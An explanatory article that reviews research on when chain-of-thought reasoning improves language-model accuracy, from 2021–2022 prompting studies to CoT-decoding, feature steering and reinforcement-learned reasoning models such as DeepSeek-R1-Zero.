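# Does chain-of-thought reasoning help language models only when they are prompted to plan or reason?

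## What is chain-of-thought reasoning, and how is its benefit measured?

In chain-of-thought (CoT) reasoning, a language model writes out intermediate steps before it gives a final answer. A language model is a neural network that continues text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on one. When asked to split a restaurant bill with a tip, a model may write only the final number, or it may write a few lines of working first. Those lines are the chain of thought, and on many problems the final answer is right more often when the model writes them. A CoT prompt is text meant to make the model write this working, either an instruction such as "think step by step" or a few solved examples placed before the question.

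A model can write a chain of thought without being asked, and it can fail to write one when asked. The question "does chain of thought help?" can therefore mean either whether the written steps raise accuracy or whether asking for them does. The answers can differ a lot for the same model on the same problems.

### How a model produces an answer

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *To CoT or Not to CoT* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the number 1854, which a model may write as two tokens, "185" and "4". A chain of thought that ends with the same number, "1856 minus 2 equals 1854", takes seven tokens.

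To produce one token, the network processes all the text so far. Numbers that represent the text enter the first layer of artificial neurons, each layer transforms them in turn, and the last layer outputs a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. One such run through the layers is called a forward pass. A function called the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the words "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The softmax turns scores of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" into probabilities of 44, 33, 15 and 8 percent. The software then picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

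The two common ways to pick the next token are greedy decoding and sampling. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here "all", so it gives the same output on every run. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so "the" would turn up in about a third of runs. Before applying the softmax, the software divides every score by a number called the temperature, and a lower temperature makes the most probable token more likely to be drawn. At a temperature of 0.5 the share of "all" rises to 59 percent, at 0.1 to 95 percent, and at 10 the four words are almost equally likely. The choice of method matters for testing because a model that samples can solve a problem on one run and miss it on the next.

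The number of layers is the same for every token, however hard the question. A model that answers at once must therefore get the answer out of the forward passes that come before the answer's first token. If it writes steps, each intermediate result becomes part of the text, and later passes can read it back instead of working it out again. One hard computation becomes a run of easier ones. (A direct answer is not an answer without computation. A good deal can happen inside the network that leaves no text, and "unwritten reasoning" is the name for it here.)

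How a model responds to a plain question depends heavily on its training. In the first stage, pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the result a base model. A base model only continues text, so it may well follow a plain question with a second question, as an exam paper would. Testers therefore usually label the question "Q:" and add "A:" after it to make an answer the likely continuation. An instruction-tuned model is trained further on instructions paired with suitable responses, and it will answer the question without these labels. If those responses include worked solutions, the model also tends to write them.

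Developers train a reasoning model, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before it answers. Reinforcement learning rewards some outputs and penalises others; for mathematics, the reward can simply depend on whether the final answer is correct. *Are More Tokens Rational* (2026) notes that reasoning models also differ from other models in keeping their thinking tokens separate from their answer tokens. Many reasoning models have a thinking setting, a control outside the prompt that turns the reasoning on or off or limits its length.

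### One problem, with and without steps

In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave two small models a word problem. Someone has 10 litres of orange drink, two-thirds of it water, and 15 litres of pineapple drink, three-fifths of it water. One litre of the orange drink spills, and the rest is mixed with the pineapple drink. How much water is in the remaining 24 litres?

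A direct answer gives only the final figure. An answer with steps also shows how to reach it. For example, to find the total amount of water in two drinks, a model might write, "There are 9 litres of orange drink left, and two-thirds of that is water, which is 6 litres. Three-fifths of the 15 litres of the other drink is water, which is 9 litres. 6 plus 9 is 15, so the answer is 15 litres."

Both models received only the problem. Mathstral-7B, which its developer Mistral tuned for mathematics, worked through the quantities in order and ended on 15. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general-purpose model from Meta, answered "16 liters" before calculating. Its calculation reached the correct total of 15, but then it subtracted the spilled litre a second time, kept going and finished by repeating 16. Pushkin and colleagues chose this problem to bring out the contrast, and they note that Llama sometimes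 writes good chains of thought too, so the example shows that such a contrast can occur but doesn't measure how often it does.

Llama's response is long and full of arithmetic, but it still counts as a direct answer. The model generates text from left to right, so nothing it wrote after "16" could have helped it reach that number. Written steps can help with an answer only if they come before it, and a tester who measures only the length of a response will miss this.

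### Three test conditions

A tester can put the same problem to the same model in three ways.

Researchers can prompt a model in three ways to measure the benefit of chain-of-thought (CoT) reasoning. The first is a direct prompt, which tells the model to answer at once. Sprague and colleagues use wording such as "immediately generate the answer". The second is a prompt that contains the problem, perhaps with a note on where to put the final answer, and neither asks for steps nor forbids them. The model then gives its default response, which may or may not contain a chain of thought. The third is a CoT prompt, which asks for reasoning. Everything else should stay the same. In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, the direct prompt and the CoT prompt differ only in their instructions about explicit reasoning, so neither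 gives an extra hint about the task.

In practice, these conditions are less distinct than the wording suggests, because a prompt can rule out steps without mentioning reasoning. Jurafsky and Martin print a typical multiple-choice prompt in which two solved examples each end in "Answer: C" and the new question ends in "Answer:". A single letter is by far the most likely continuation, so a score from such a prompt belongs with the answer-at-once condition, even though the prompt never tells the model to skip the working.

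The term "left alone" has a similar weakness, because chat products usually put a system prompt, a block of standing instructions, in front of whatever the user types. According to Jurafsky and Martin, the system prompt for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 is 1,700 words long and asks, among other things, for concise responses to very simple questions and thorough ones to complex questions. A tester who types a bare problem into a product like that has added no instruction about reasoning, but the system prompt already contains something close to one.

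A model told to answer directly may still reason in its output. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-32B for the area of a rectangle whose length is twice its width and whose diagonal is 5√5. Its thinking setting was off and the prompt said "Give the final answer directly without any reasoning", but the model set up Pythagoras's theorem, solved for the width and arrived at 50. It gave the bare answer only when the researchers began its response with "The answer is". One case is little evidence about models in general, but it shows that testers have to read the outputs. Sprague and colleagues tracked where the answer appeared in each output to make sure that the direct-answer prompts produced it early.

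In reasoning models, switching off the thinking setting and adding "think step by step" to the prompt are independent choices. Lei and colleagues test a condition that combines them. To measure the prompt's effect, a tester has to keep the setting fixed and report whether it was on or off.

### Two gains from three scores

The gain from written reasoning is a model's accuracy when it writes out its steps minus its accuracy when it answers directly. The gain from the prompt is the model's accuracy with a chain-of-thought prompt minus the accuracy of its default response.

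Suppose a tester gives a model 100 problems under each of three conditions. The model solves 40 when told to answer at once, 75 when given no instruction about reasoning, and 78 when told to reason. If it followed both instructions, writing no steps before the answer in the first condition and always writing them in the last, then the written steps account for up to 38 points (78 − 40). The prompt to reason adds 3 of those points (78 − 75), and the model gains the other 35 when the tester stops forbidding the steps.

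The figure of 38 is an upper limit on the benefit of the steps, because the two prompts also differ in other ways. Telling a model to answer immediately might itself lower its score, for example because such instructions were rare in its training data. Writing out steps also takes extra computation, and Sprague and colleagues argue that a truly fair comparison would use the same amount on both sides, for instance by combining the direct answers to several different prompts.

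If a researcher runs only the two outer conditions, the scores of 40 and 78 don't show how much of the 38-point difference comes from the CoT prompt. Nearly all of it would come from the prompt in another model with the same two scores, but not in this one. The table compares the two models, using invented figures.

| Problems solved out of 100 | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Told to answer at once | 40 | 40 |
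| Left alone | 75 | 42 |
| Told to reason | 78 | 78 |
| Gain from written reasoning (at most) | 38 | 38 |
| Gain from the prompt | 3 | 36 |

Model B hardly improves unless it is prompted to reason, while Model A does almost as well without the prompt as with it. Only the middle row shows this difference, so the other two scores can't distinguish the models, however precisely they are measured.

The 3-point gain for Model A is also uncertain. Suppose the prompt corrected three wrong answers and spoiled no right ones. If the prompt had no effect and each change was a coin toss, all three changes would still go in the same direction one time in four. The prompt could also have corrected twelve answers and spoiled nine, which would be a quite different effect with the same net gain. The totals also don't show how the prompt helped, if it did. It may have led the model to write steps on the few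 problems where it wrote none by default, or it may have improved steps the model would have written anyway. To find out, the tester has to compare the responses problem by problem.

Many published comparisons don't include a condition in which the model is free to either reason or answer directly. Sprague and colleagues searched the papers of three 2024 conferences for experiments that compared CoT prompts with direct-answer prompts, and found 1,218 such comparisons in 110 papers. Their main finding, that CoT helps mostly in mathematics and logic, is therefore about the gain from written reasoning. These comparisons alone cannot show whether a model reasons only when prompted to, because every prompt in them specifies whether to reason.

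Other designs leave out a different condition. Pushkin and colleagues measure the gain from a CoT prompt by comparing the bare problem with the same problem plus the prompt. They never tell a model to answer at once, so they don't measure the value of the steps themselves. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) gives every reasoning model the words "Please reason step by step" along with the question, so it doesn't show what those models would have written without them. Including the words follows the developers' own recommendations and is sensible for the paper's purpose.

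Elicitation is the set of choices a tester makes to draw out a model's performance: the prompt, the sampling, any tools, the token budget and any further training. Elicited performance is the score under one particular elicitation, while latent capability is what the same model could do under the best elicitation within stated limits. Model A's scores of 40, 75 and 78 percent are three elicited performances of one network with the same weights. A tester who ran only the first condition and reported that the model can solve 40 percent of such problems would have given the correct score for that condition but understated what the model can do. Even 78 percent is closer to a lower bound on latent capability than a measurement of it, since another prompt or a larger budget might reach 85. Showing that a model lacks an ability altogether requires other kinds of evidence.

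## Why did early studies suggest that models reason only when asked?

The best-known experiments of 2021 and 2022 compared answers that followed written steps with answers given immediately. The differences were so large that asking for steps seemed to give models the ability to reason. But these experiments didn't test what the models would write by default, when prompted for neither steps nor an immediate answer.

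### Scratchpads

In 2021 large models could write short programs, but they struggled to add long numbers or to predict what a program would output. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) suspected that this was partly because the models had to do the whole computation in one forward pass. They let the model write intermediate results before the answer, in what they called a scratchpad. For 29 + 57, the model writes that 9 + 7 gives 6 with 1 to carry, then that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8, and then gives the answer, 86.

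The team mostly trained models to write out their steps in a scratchpad rather than asking them to. They further trained models with up to a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network, and the usual measure of its size) on sums of up to eight digits. Above a certain size, models that used the scratchpad learned to add, while models that saw only sums and answers failed at every size. The scratchpad models had also seen more information in training, which might have explained the difference, so the team retrained one to answer directly. Its earlier practice with scratchpads brought no significant benefit, which suggests that the model had to write the steps during the test.

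One of their tests used something close to what people now call a chain-of-thought prompt. They gave a model with 137 billion parameters four solved examples of evaluating a polynomial, with no extra training. It solved 8.8 percent of new problems when the examples showed only answers and 20.1 percent when they showed the steps.

Writing out steps did not always help. On Python programs written by people, with only 374 programming tasks to train on, the scratchpad model got 5.1 percent of test tasks right and the direct model 10.3 percent. Nye and colleagues then added some 17,000 programs that the model itself had generated. The scratchpad score rose to 17.3 percent, while the direct score fell to 5.1 percent. A model has to produce good steps before it can benefit from them, and here that took much more training data. Nye and colleagues also proposed reinforcement learning, with a reward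 for correct answers, as a way to teach use of the scratchpad without worked examples, and developers later trained reasoning models in roughly that way.

### Worked examples in the prompt

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used prompts without any extra training. For most of their arithmetic tests, they put eight solved problems before each question. The chain-of-thought prompt included the working for each problem, while the baseline prompt gave only the answers. One question asks how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6 more. With the baseline prompt, the model answered 27. With the chain-of-thought prompt, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, the correct answer.

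On GSM8K, a standard set of math word problems, chain-of-thought prompting raised the score of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM from 17.9 to 56.9 percent. It raised the score of OpenAI's text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 tuned to follow instructions, from 15.6 to 46.9 percent. On problems that need a single operation, PaLM scored 94.1 percent with or without the prompting, so the gain came from problems with several steps.

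The team tested whether the steps helped only by giving the model more tokens, and hence more computation, before it answered. LaMDA, another Google model, solved 6.5 percent of GSM8K when the examples gave only answers and 14.3 percent when they included steps. It solved 6.4 percent when a row of dots replaced the steps, and 6.1 percent when the steps came after the answer. The improvement seems to have depended on the content of the steps and on their coming before the answer.

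The baseline here is a direct-answer condition, since a model that has just read eight bare answers will very probably write another. PaLM's 39 points are therefore a gain from written reasoning, and they don't show what PaLM would have done with the question alone. Wei and colleagues concluded that standard prompting gives only a lower bound on what a model can do.

### "Let's think step by step"

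A few months later Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, removed the examples too. They followed each question with "A: Let's think step by step." and let the model continue. A second prompt added "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is" to everything so far, and the model filled in the number. Adding "Let's think step by step" raised text-davinci-002's accuracy from 17.7 to 78.7 percent on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems, and from 10.4 to 40.7 percent on GSM8K. PaLM improved by similar amounts.

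This result probably did the most to suggest that models reason only when asked. The prompt taught no method, so the ability must already have been in the model. But the baseline prompt ended with "The answer (arabic numerals) is", which left no room for the model to write out its working. The 17.7 percent score therefore reflects performance without written steps, and the 61-point jump combines the effect of asking for steps with the effect of no longer preventing them.

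Another experiment in the paper comes closer to showing how the model responds by default. Kojima and colleagues tried sixteen openings for the model's answers on MultiArith, including "Let's think step by step" and some that had nothing to do with reasoning. "Abrakadabra!" scored 15.5 percent, "It's a beautiful day." 13.1, and a remark about a good restaurant nearby 17.5. With these unrelated openings, the model could still write out its working before a second prompt asked for the number, but it did no better than when it had to answer at once. "Let's think" alone reached 57.5 percent and "First," reached 77.3. So text-davinci-002 apparently did not write useful steps unless something prompted it to. The evidence is indirect, since an odd remark at the start of an answer could itself hurt a model's performance, and a bare "A:" would have been a better test.

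The wording of the baseline prompt could also create a large apparent gain. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the model scored 12.7 percent without steps and 54.8 percent with them. The first score is far worse than guessing, presumably because the model often failed to say yes or no in a form the scoring software could find. When the researchers shortened the answer prompt from "The answer (Yes or No) is" to "The answer is", the model scored 54.3 percent without steps and 52.3 percent with them, so adding steps now lowered the score by two points instead of raising it by 42.

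### Tasks that looked out of reach

The same pattern appeared across a whole set of tasks, BIG-Bench Hard. They were selected from BIG-bench, a large collaborative collection of tests for language models, and models had done badly on them with standard worked examples. *Opening the Black Box*, a survey of research on multi-step reasoning (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), reports that Suzgun and colleagues found models could solve many of them with a CoT prompt. The tasks that became solvable were those that need several steps, such as manipulating symbols.

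On some BIG-bench tasks, direct answers understated what a model could do. One task describes a series of swaps among three objects and asks where one of them ends up. text-davinci-002 scored 31.3 percent with direct answers, about what guessing would give, and Kojima and colleagues raised this to 52.4 percent with their one-sentence prompt. Another task asks whether a sentence about sport is plausible. In tests by Wei and colleagues, PaLM scored 80.5 percent with direct answers, below the 84 percent of an unaided sports enthusiast, and 95.4 percent with worked examples. A tester who ran only the direct condition would have wrongly concluded that text-davinci-002 couldn't follow the swaps at all and that PaLM knew less about sport than a keen fan.

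### Did only large models benefit?

Wei and colleagues also claimed that the benefit is "emergent", meaning that it is absent in small models and can't be predicted by extrapolating from them. They put the threshold at around 100 billion parameters. Their own GSM8K scores show a rougher picture. (The GPT-3 sizes are presumed, because the names of OpenAI's models did not reveal them.)

| Model | Parameters | Solved with bare-answer examples (%) | Solved with worked examples (%) |
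|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 |
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| LaMDA | 68 billion | 5.7 | 8.2 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 |

The smallest models did slightly worse with reasoning steps. But the steps tripled the score of the 62-billion-parameter PaLM, which is well under the supposed threshold, and that model gained more than LaMDA, which is over twice its size. Size alone therefore can't explain the gains. The paper notes that larger models usually differ in other ways too, such as the amount of computation used to train them.

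Training after pre-training may also have mattered, though the evidence is mixed. Kojima and colleagues report large gains from their sentence even for the original GPT-3, a base model. Wang, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, tried worked examples on the 175-billion-parameter version of that model and saw little gain. They describe those runs as preliminary, and the two studies used different prompts, so it is hard to say how much the findings disagree.

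Small models did write steps when asked, but the steps were fluent and illogical, and the text often repeated itself or never reached an answer. When the 62-billion-parameter PaLM was asked how many 6-inch pieces someone can cut from 4 feet of wire, it multiplied 4 by 6 to get 24. The largest PaLM converted 4 feet to 48 inches first and got 8. The weaker models could not write good steps, whatever the request. The threshold therefore describes the models and prompts of 2022, and it is a poor guide to how many parameters a model needs if its developers have trained it on worked solutions.

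### What in the prompt did the work?

Wang and colleagues tested whether worked examples teach a model how to solve problems. If they do, examples with bad reasoning should make the model fail, so the researchers rewrote the reasoning in the examples they gave text-davinci-002. In one example, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The correct reasoning adds 32 and 42 to get 74, then subtracts 35 to get 39. The rewritten version starts from the sister having 10 more chocolates than Leah, adds 35 to get 45, then subtracts an unexplained 6 to reach the same answer, 39.

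The model solved 15.4 percent of the GSM8K sample when the examples in its prompt gave only answers, 48.5 percent when they included valid working, and 39.5 percent when the working was nonsense. The paper describes the nonsense as keeping over 80 percent of the performance, which is true but flattering, since that includes the 15.4 percent baseline. The nonsense preserved 24 points of the 33-point gain, or nearly three-quarters. More tellingly, when the model reached the right answer after reading nonsense examples, its own steps were almost always sound.

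Other kinds of damage to the examples lowered accuracy far more. When the team scrambled the order of the steps, accuracy fell to 23.1 percent. When they filled the working with irrelevant numbers and phrases, it fell to 11.0 percent, below the score with no working. To work well, the steps had to look relevant to the question and well ordered, even if their logic was wrong.

Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022), in *Text and Patterns*, found similar results with the 62-billion-parameter PaLM. The model scored 10.1 percent on GSM8K when the examples in its prompt showed only answers, and 27.4 percent when they also showed normal working. It still scored 24.4 percent when the examples contained false equations, such as 5 + 3 = 7, and 25.7 percent when Greek letters replaced the numbers. Examples with equations but no words gave 10.0 percent, no better than answers alone.

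Their sports task is an exception. Each example names the player's sport and the sport the activity belongs to, and the sentence is plausible if the two match. When Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh put in wrong sports, accuracy dropped from 93.7 to 46.0 percent, well below the 71.1 percent the model reached when the examples gave only answers. The model can ignore a false sum in an arithmetic example because it has seen many true ones. But the sports examples also had to show what the question meant, and they couldn't do that with the wrong sports.

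The arithmetic result also held in newer models. *Can ChatGPT Defend its Belief in Truth?* (2023) reused Wang and colleagues' invalid examples and reported that accuracy barely changed. ChatGPT solved 79.2 percent of the GSM8K problems and GPT-4 solved 89.5 percent.

Wang and colleagues infer that the models learned most of their reasoning ability in pre-training, and that the examples mainly showed what form the output should take. That seems right for arithmetic if "form" is read broadly. Kojima and colleagues gave text-davinci-002 worked examples from a multiple-choice test of common sense, then tested it on MultiArith problems. It solved 27.0 percent, compared with 88.2 percent when the worked examples were arithmetic. If any example of reasoning were enough to make the model reason, it should have scored much higher with the common-sense examples.

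### Could not, or did not?

These experiments support a modest version of the claim that models reason only when asked. The models of 2022 seem to have rarely written useful steps by default, although the main baselines prevented them from writing steps and so did not measure how often they would. The evidence fits poorly with the stronger claim that the models could not reason unless a prompt supplied the method, because a model that wrote a sound derivation after reading eight nonsensical ones did not get the method from the prompt.

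Failure under several prompts also doesn't show that a model lacks an ability. Wei and colleagues tried to get models to reverse a list of five items, and two of them couldn't write a CoT prompt that worked despite their best efforts. A third wrote one that enabled the models to solve the task perfectly. If the third person hadn't tried, the paper might have listed reversing a list among the things these models can't do.

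Later models behave differently, and many write out their steps when they get only the question, as Mathstral-7B did with the two fruit drinks.

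## Can a model reason step by step without being asked?

A model can write out reasoning steps without being prompted to reason. A tester can get it to do so by changing how the software picks its first token, or by changing the network's activations as it runs. Developers can also train a model to write steps by default. Of these methods, only training changes the response that ordinary users get by default.

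### Looking past the most probable first word

Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, gave a base model only the question and a bare "A:", a test missing from the main experiments of 2022. With greedy decoding, Google's PaLM-2 Large solved 34.8 percent of GSM8K this way and 75.1 percent with a CoT prompt. The prompt added about 40 points, so this base model depended heavily on it. Without the prompt, the model sometimes wrote steps anyway (on a problem about selling duck eggs, the greedy response does the subtraction first and gets the right answer), but it often went straight to a number.

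They then looked at what the model would have written if it had begun differently. Their method, CoT-decoding, takes the ten most probable first tokens instead of only the top one and continues greedily from each, which gives ten responses to the same prompt. It then finds the final answer in each response and measures how far ahead the model's preferred token was at each position in that answer:

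Δ = (1/n) × Σ (p₁ − p₂)

Here n is the number of tokens in the answer, and p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the most probable and second most probable tokens at a given position. For the answer "60", Δ is the average of p₁ − p₂ for "6" and for "0". Wang and Zhou call Δ the model's confidence in its answer, and CoT-decoding keeps the response with the highest Δ.

One of their problems was to find the cost of 16 glasses when one glass costs $5 and every second glass costs only 60 percent of that. The right answer is $64, for eight glasses at $5 and eight at $3. PaLM-2's greedy response was "$60.00", with a confidence of 0.029. Several other openings also led immediately to 60, with confidences no higher than 0.058, so a majority vote would have picked 60. When the model began with "We", the tenth most probable opening, it calculated that 16 glasses at full price cost $80, took 40 percent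 off the price of eight of them, and reached $64 with a confidence of 0.994.

The confidence is probably so high because the answer follows easily from the line before it, such as "80 − 16". But it would follow just as easily if the model had made a mistake earlier, so a high Δ is better evidence that the model wrote out its working than that the working is correct. On the first 100 GSM8K problems, the most confident of the ten responses contained a chain of thought 88 times, while CoT-decoding got 72 of the answers right.

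The method did best on the seemingly trivial task of determining whether a celebrity was born in an even or odd year. Asked about Nicolas Cage, PaLM-2 Large incorrectly answered "odd" under greedy decoding. With two of the alternative openings, it first wrote "1964" and then correctly answered "even". The model could already recall the year, but it had to write it down before it could use it reliably. Over 100 celebrities, accuracy rose from 57 percent, not much better than guessing, to 95 percent.

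Ordinary sampling also picks less probable tokens now and then, but it didn't work as a substitute for CoT-decoding. On GSM8K, the base model Mistral-7B solved 9.9 percent of problems with greedy decoding and only 7.5 percent when sampled at a temperature of 0.7. Wang and Zhou attribute this to the model's strong tendency to answer directly, which leaves too little variety in the first token. If "We" has a 1 percent chance of coming first, ten samples would include it only about one time in ten, and a majority vote would then discard it. CoT-decoding tries "We" every time, as long as it is among the ten most probable first tokens.

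The table gives their results on GSM8K. "Vote" means that the model samples ten responses and the most common answer wins.

| Method | Responses per problem | Mistral-7B (%) | PaLM-2 Large (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only, greedy | 1 | 9.9 | 34.8 |
| Question only, vote | 10 | 12.9 | 40.6 |
| Question only, CoT-decoding | 10 | 25.1 | 63.2 |
| CoT prompt | 1 | 17.5 | 75.1 |
| CoT prompt, vote | 10 | 39.4 | 85.3 |

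CoT-decoding shows that these base models could already write useful steps without being prompted to. Their default output here, the greedy response, mostly had no steps, so the result doesn't show that they reason by default. Prompting also still worked better. PaLM-2 Large did better with one prompted response than with the best of ten unprompted ones, and with ten responses on each side, prompting was ahead by 14 points for Mistral and 22 for PaLM-2. So a CoT prompt seems to do more than make the model choose a chain of thought that is already among its top ten responses. It may also lead to better steps, though these scores aren't enough to establish that.

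### Changing a feature inside the network

The numbers that pass through a layer of a network are hard to interpret directly, so researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites them as a mixture of "features", only a few of which are active at once. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (January 2026) uses one to look for features that a chain-of-thought prompt activates.

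The researchers ran 1,000 GSM8K training problems through each model, once with a CoT prompt and once with an instruction to answer "directly without explanations". They recorded how active each feature was as the model produced its first token, averaged this over the problems, and shortlisted the features whose averages differed most between the two prompts. Then they boosted the shortlisted features one at a time and kept those that consistently helped.

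In the test, the model was prompted to give only the answer. The software changed the model's processing only while it computed its first token. It raised the chosen features by a multiple of their usual size, translated that change back into the layer's own numbers, and added it to them. The table shows the GSM8K results for the six instruction-tuned models in the main experiment.

| Model | Features changed | Bare answer demanded (%) | Same prompt, steered (%) | CoT prompt (%) |
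|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 24.5 | 73.3 | 79.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1 | 46.7 | 88.8 | 96.1 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 5 | 7.9 | 60.6 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 5 | 34.5 | 60.0 | 61.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 10 | 8.4 | 74.0 | 78.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 10 | 18.2 | 70.9 | 92.7 |

Steering recovered at least 70 percent of the difference between the two prompts in every model, often with much shorter reasoning. Llama-3.3-70B wrote 53 tokens on average when steered and 268 with the CoT prompt. Steering worked on the Qwen models even though their prompt also contained a switch that turns thinking off.

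The Qwen comparison may overstate steering's advantage over prompting, though. On GPQA, a harder science test, Qwen3-4B's responses to the CoT prompt average 510 tokens with a standard deviation of only 12, which suggests that a limit of about 512 tokens cut nearly all of them off. If the same limit applied to GSM8K, where responses to the CoT prompt average 421 tokens, the prompted score of 61.1 percent is probably too low.

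The features came from arithmetic problems and worked less well on other tasks. On logic puzzles about the order of three objects, steering raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 50.8 to 61.6 percent, while the CoT prompt raised it to 77.2 percent. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell from 94.0 to 93.6 percent with steering and rose to 100 percent with the prompt.

Without steering, Llama-3.1-8B's most probable first tokens on GSM8K include "$", "16" and "12". With steering, the top token becomes "Let", as in "Let's". Outwardly, this is very close to CoT-decoding, because in both cases the model starts with a word that leads into an explanation, then continues from there. When the researchers boosted the same single feature at a later token, the effect dropped sharply and soon nearly vanished.

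So the feature may have less to do with reasoning than with the words that usually introduce it. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) give good reason to suspect this in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* They selected features that were much more active on reasoning text than on other text, then inserted a few of the tokens most associated with each feature into passages that contained no reasoning. Between 45 and 90 percent of the features became active, depending on the model, layer and dataset. For each remaining feature, they had a language model write passages without reasoning that activated it and paraphrases of real reasoning that did not. No feature passed all their tests, and scores barely changed in their own small steering study.

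The steering researchers have some answers to this. A prompt that asked the model to restate the problem using "First", "Next" and "Therefore", but without calculating anything, activated the Llama feature even less than the prompt that demanded only an answer. The researchers also removed 25 such features from Qwen3-4B while it followed a CoT prompt. Its GSM8K score fell from 61.1 to 12.1 percent, although its responses stayed as long as before. But removing 25 features at every step could damage a model in ways unrelated to reasoning. The GPQA score didn't fall, which might be evidence against general damage, but it was already below chance and had little room to fall.

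In Llama-3.1-8B, the feature's activity was also unrelated to whether an answer was correct. The researchers interpret it as a sign that the model has entered a certain mode, and the evidence doesn't seem to support a stronger claim. The question here hardly depends on that interpretation, because adjusting a single feature at a single token supplies no arithmetic. Even if the adjustment only made Llama say "Let", the model produced the working that followed by itself, despite being instructed not to.

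### Training a model to write steps by default

Instruction tuning on worked solutions is the simplest way to make a model reason step by step by default. In Wang and Zhou's tests, the instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B solved 31.2 percent of GSM8K with greedy decoding and no CoT prompt, compared with 9.9 percent for the base model. CoT-decoding still raised that to 38.2 percent, because the tuned model sometimes gave an answer before working through the problem. In one case it wrote "16" and only then began its working, the same mistake Llama made with the fruit drinks.

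Worked solutions are expensive to collect, and a model trained on them learns to imitate whoever wrote them. Reinforcement learning needs only problems whose answers a program can check. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, that the company trained this way directly from a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions.

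Each training step used 32 problems. The model sampled 16 responses to each, and a program gave one reward for a correct answer and another for keeping to the required format, regardless of the content of the reasoning. Suppose that 4 of the 16 responses to a problem are correct and all 16 keep to the format. A correct response then earns 2 and a wrong one earns 1, so the average is 1.25. The training algorithm, GRPO, subtracts that average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, which here is about 0.43. This gives correct responses a value of about +1.7 and wrong ones about −0.6. The update then makes the tokens of the correct responses somewhat more probable and those of the wrong ones somewhat less. If all 16 responses earn the same reward, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

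After 10,400 such steps, accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students, had risen from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Responses grew longer throughout training. Both length and accuracy jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek raised the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. The model increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, and at one point its use of the word "wait" rose sharply.

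DeepSeek gave R1-Zero a CoT prompt with every training problem, so the model did not learn to reason without being asked. The prompt was a template, a fixed text describing an assistant that first thinks about the reasoning process and then gives the answer, with the thinking and the answer in separate marked sections. A format reward also trained the model to use those sections.

That weakens R1-Zero as evidence of unprompted reasoning, but not as evidence of what training can do. The template included a general instruction to think, but no instruction to write long responses, check work or try again. The starting score of 15.6 percent was presumably measured with the same template. If so, the template can't explain the rise to 77.9 percent. Because software can add a template automatically, a user can type only the problem and still get a long chain of thought. Whether such a model "reasons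 without being asked" depends on whether the template counts as part of the prompt. In an evaluation it should count, because removing it changes what is being tested.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, tested how much templates matter to base models before any reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-V3-Base needed a template badly because it often continued the text of the question instead of answering when it had none. The Qwen2.5 base models did not need one. The table shows Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average over five mathematics tests and its score on one of them, MATH500.

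| What surrounded the question | Average of five tests (%) | MATH500 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 38.2 | 69.0 |
| Qwen's template, which asks for step-by-step reasoning | 26.5 | 50.6 |
| Four solved examples | 23.8 | 61.6 |
| R1-Zero's template | 0.0 | 0.0 |

A model is unlikely to get 69 percent on MATH500, a set of competition-style problems, without writing any working, so this base model apparently reasons by default. It does worse when asked to reason. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers included questions joined to their answers in the pre-training text, which would make the model "base" in name only. The zero also shows that a template's wording can matter a lot, since the one DeepSeek used for R1-Zero left this model able to solve almost nothing.

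They also looked for signs of the self-checking that DeepSeek had described as emerging during training, and found them in DeepSeek-V3-Base before that training began. On a question about Pascal's triangle, the base model wrote "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." This is less surprising given the pre-training text. *DeepSeek-R1* discloses that it contained a great deal of mathematics and code, including many written-out chains of reasoning, and that some of the web pages held answers generated by OpenAI's models.

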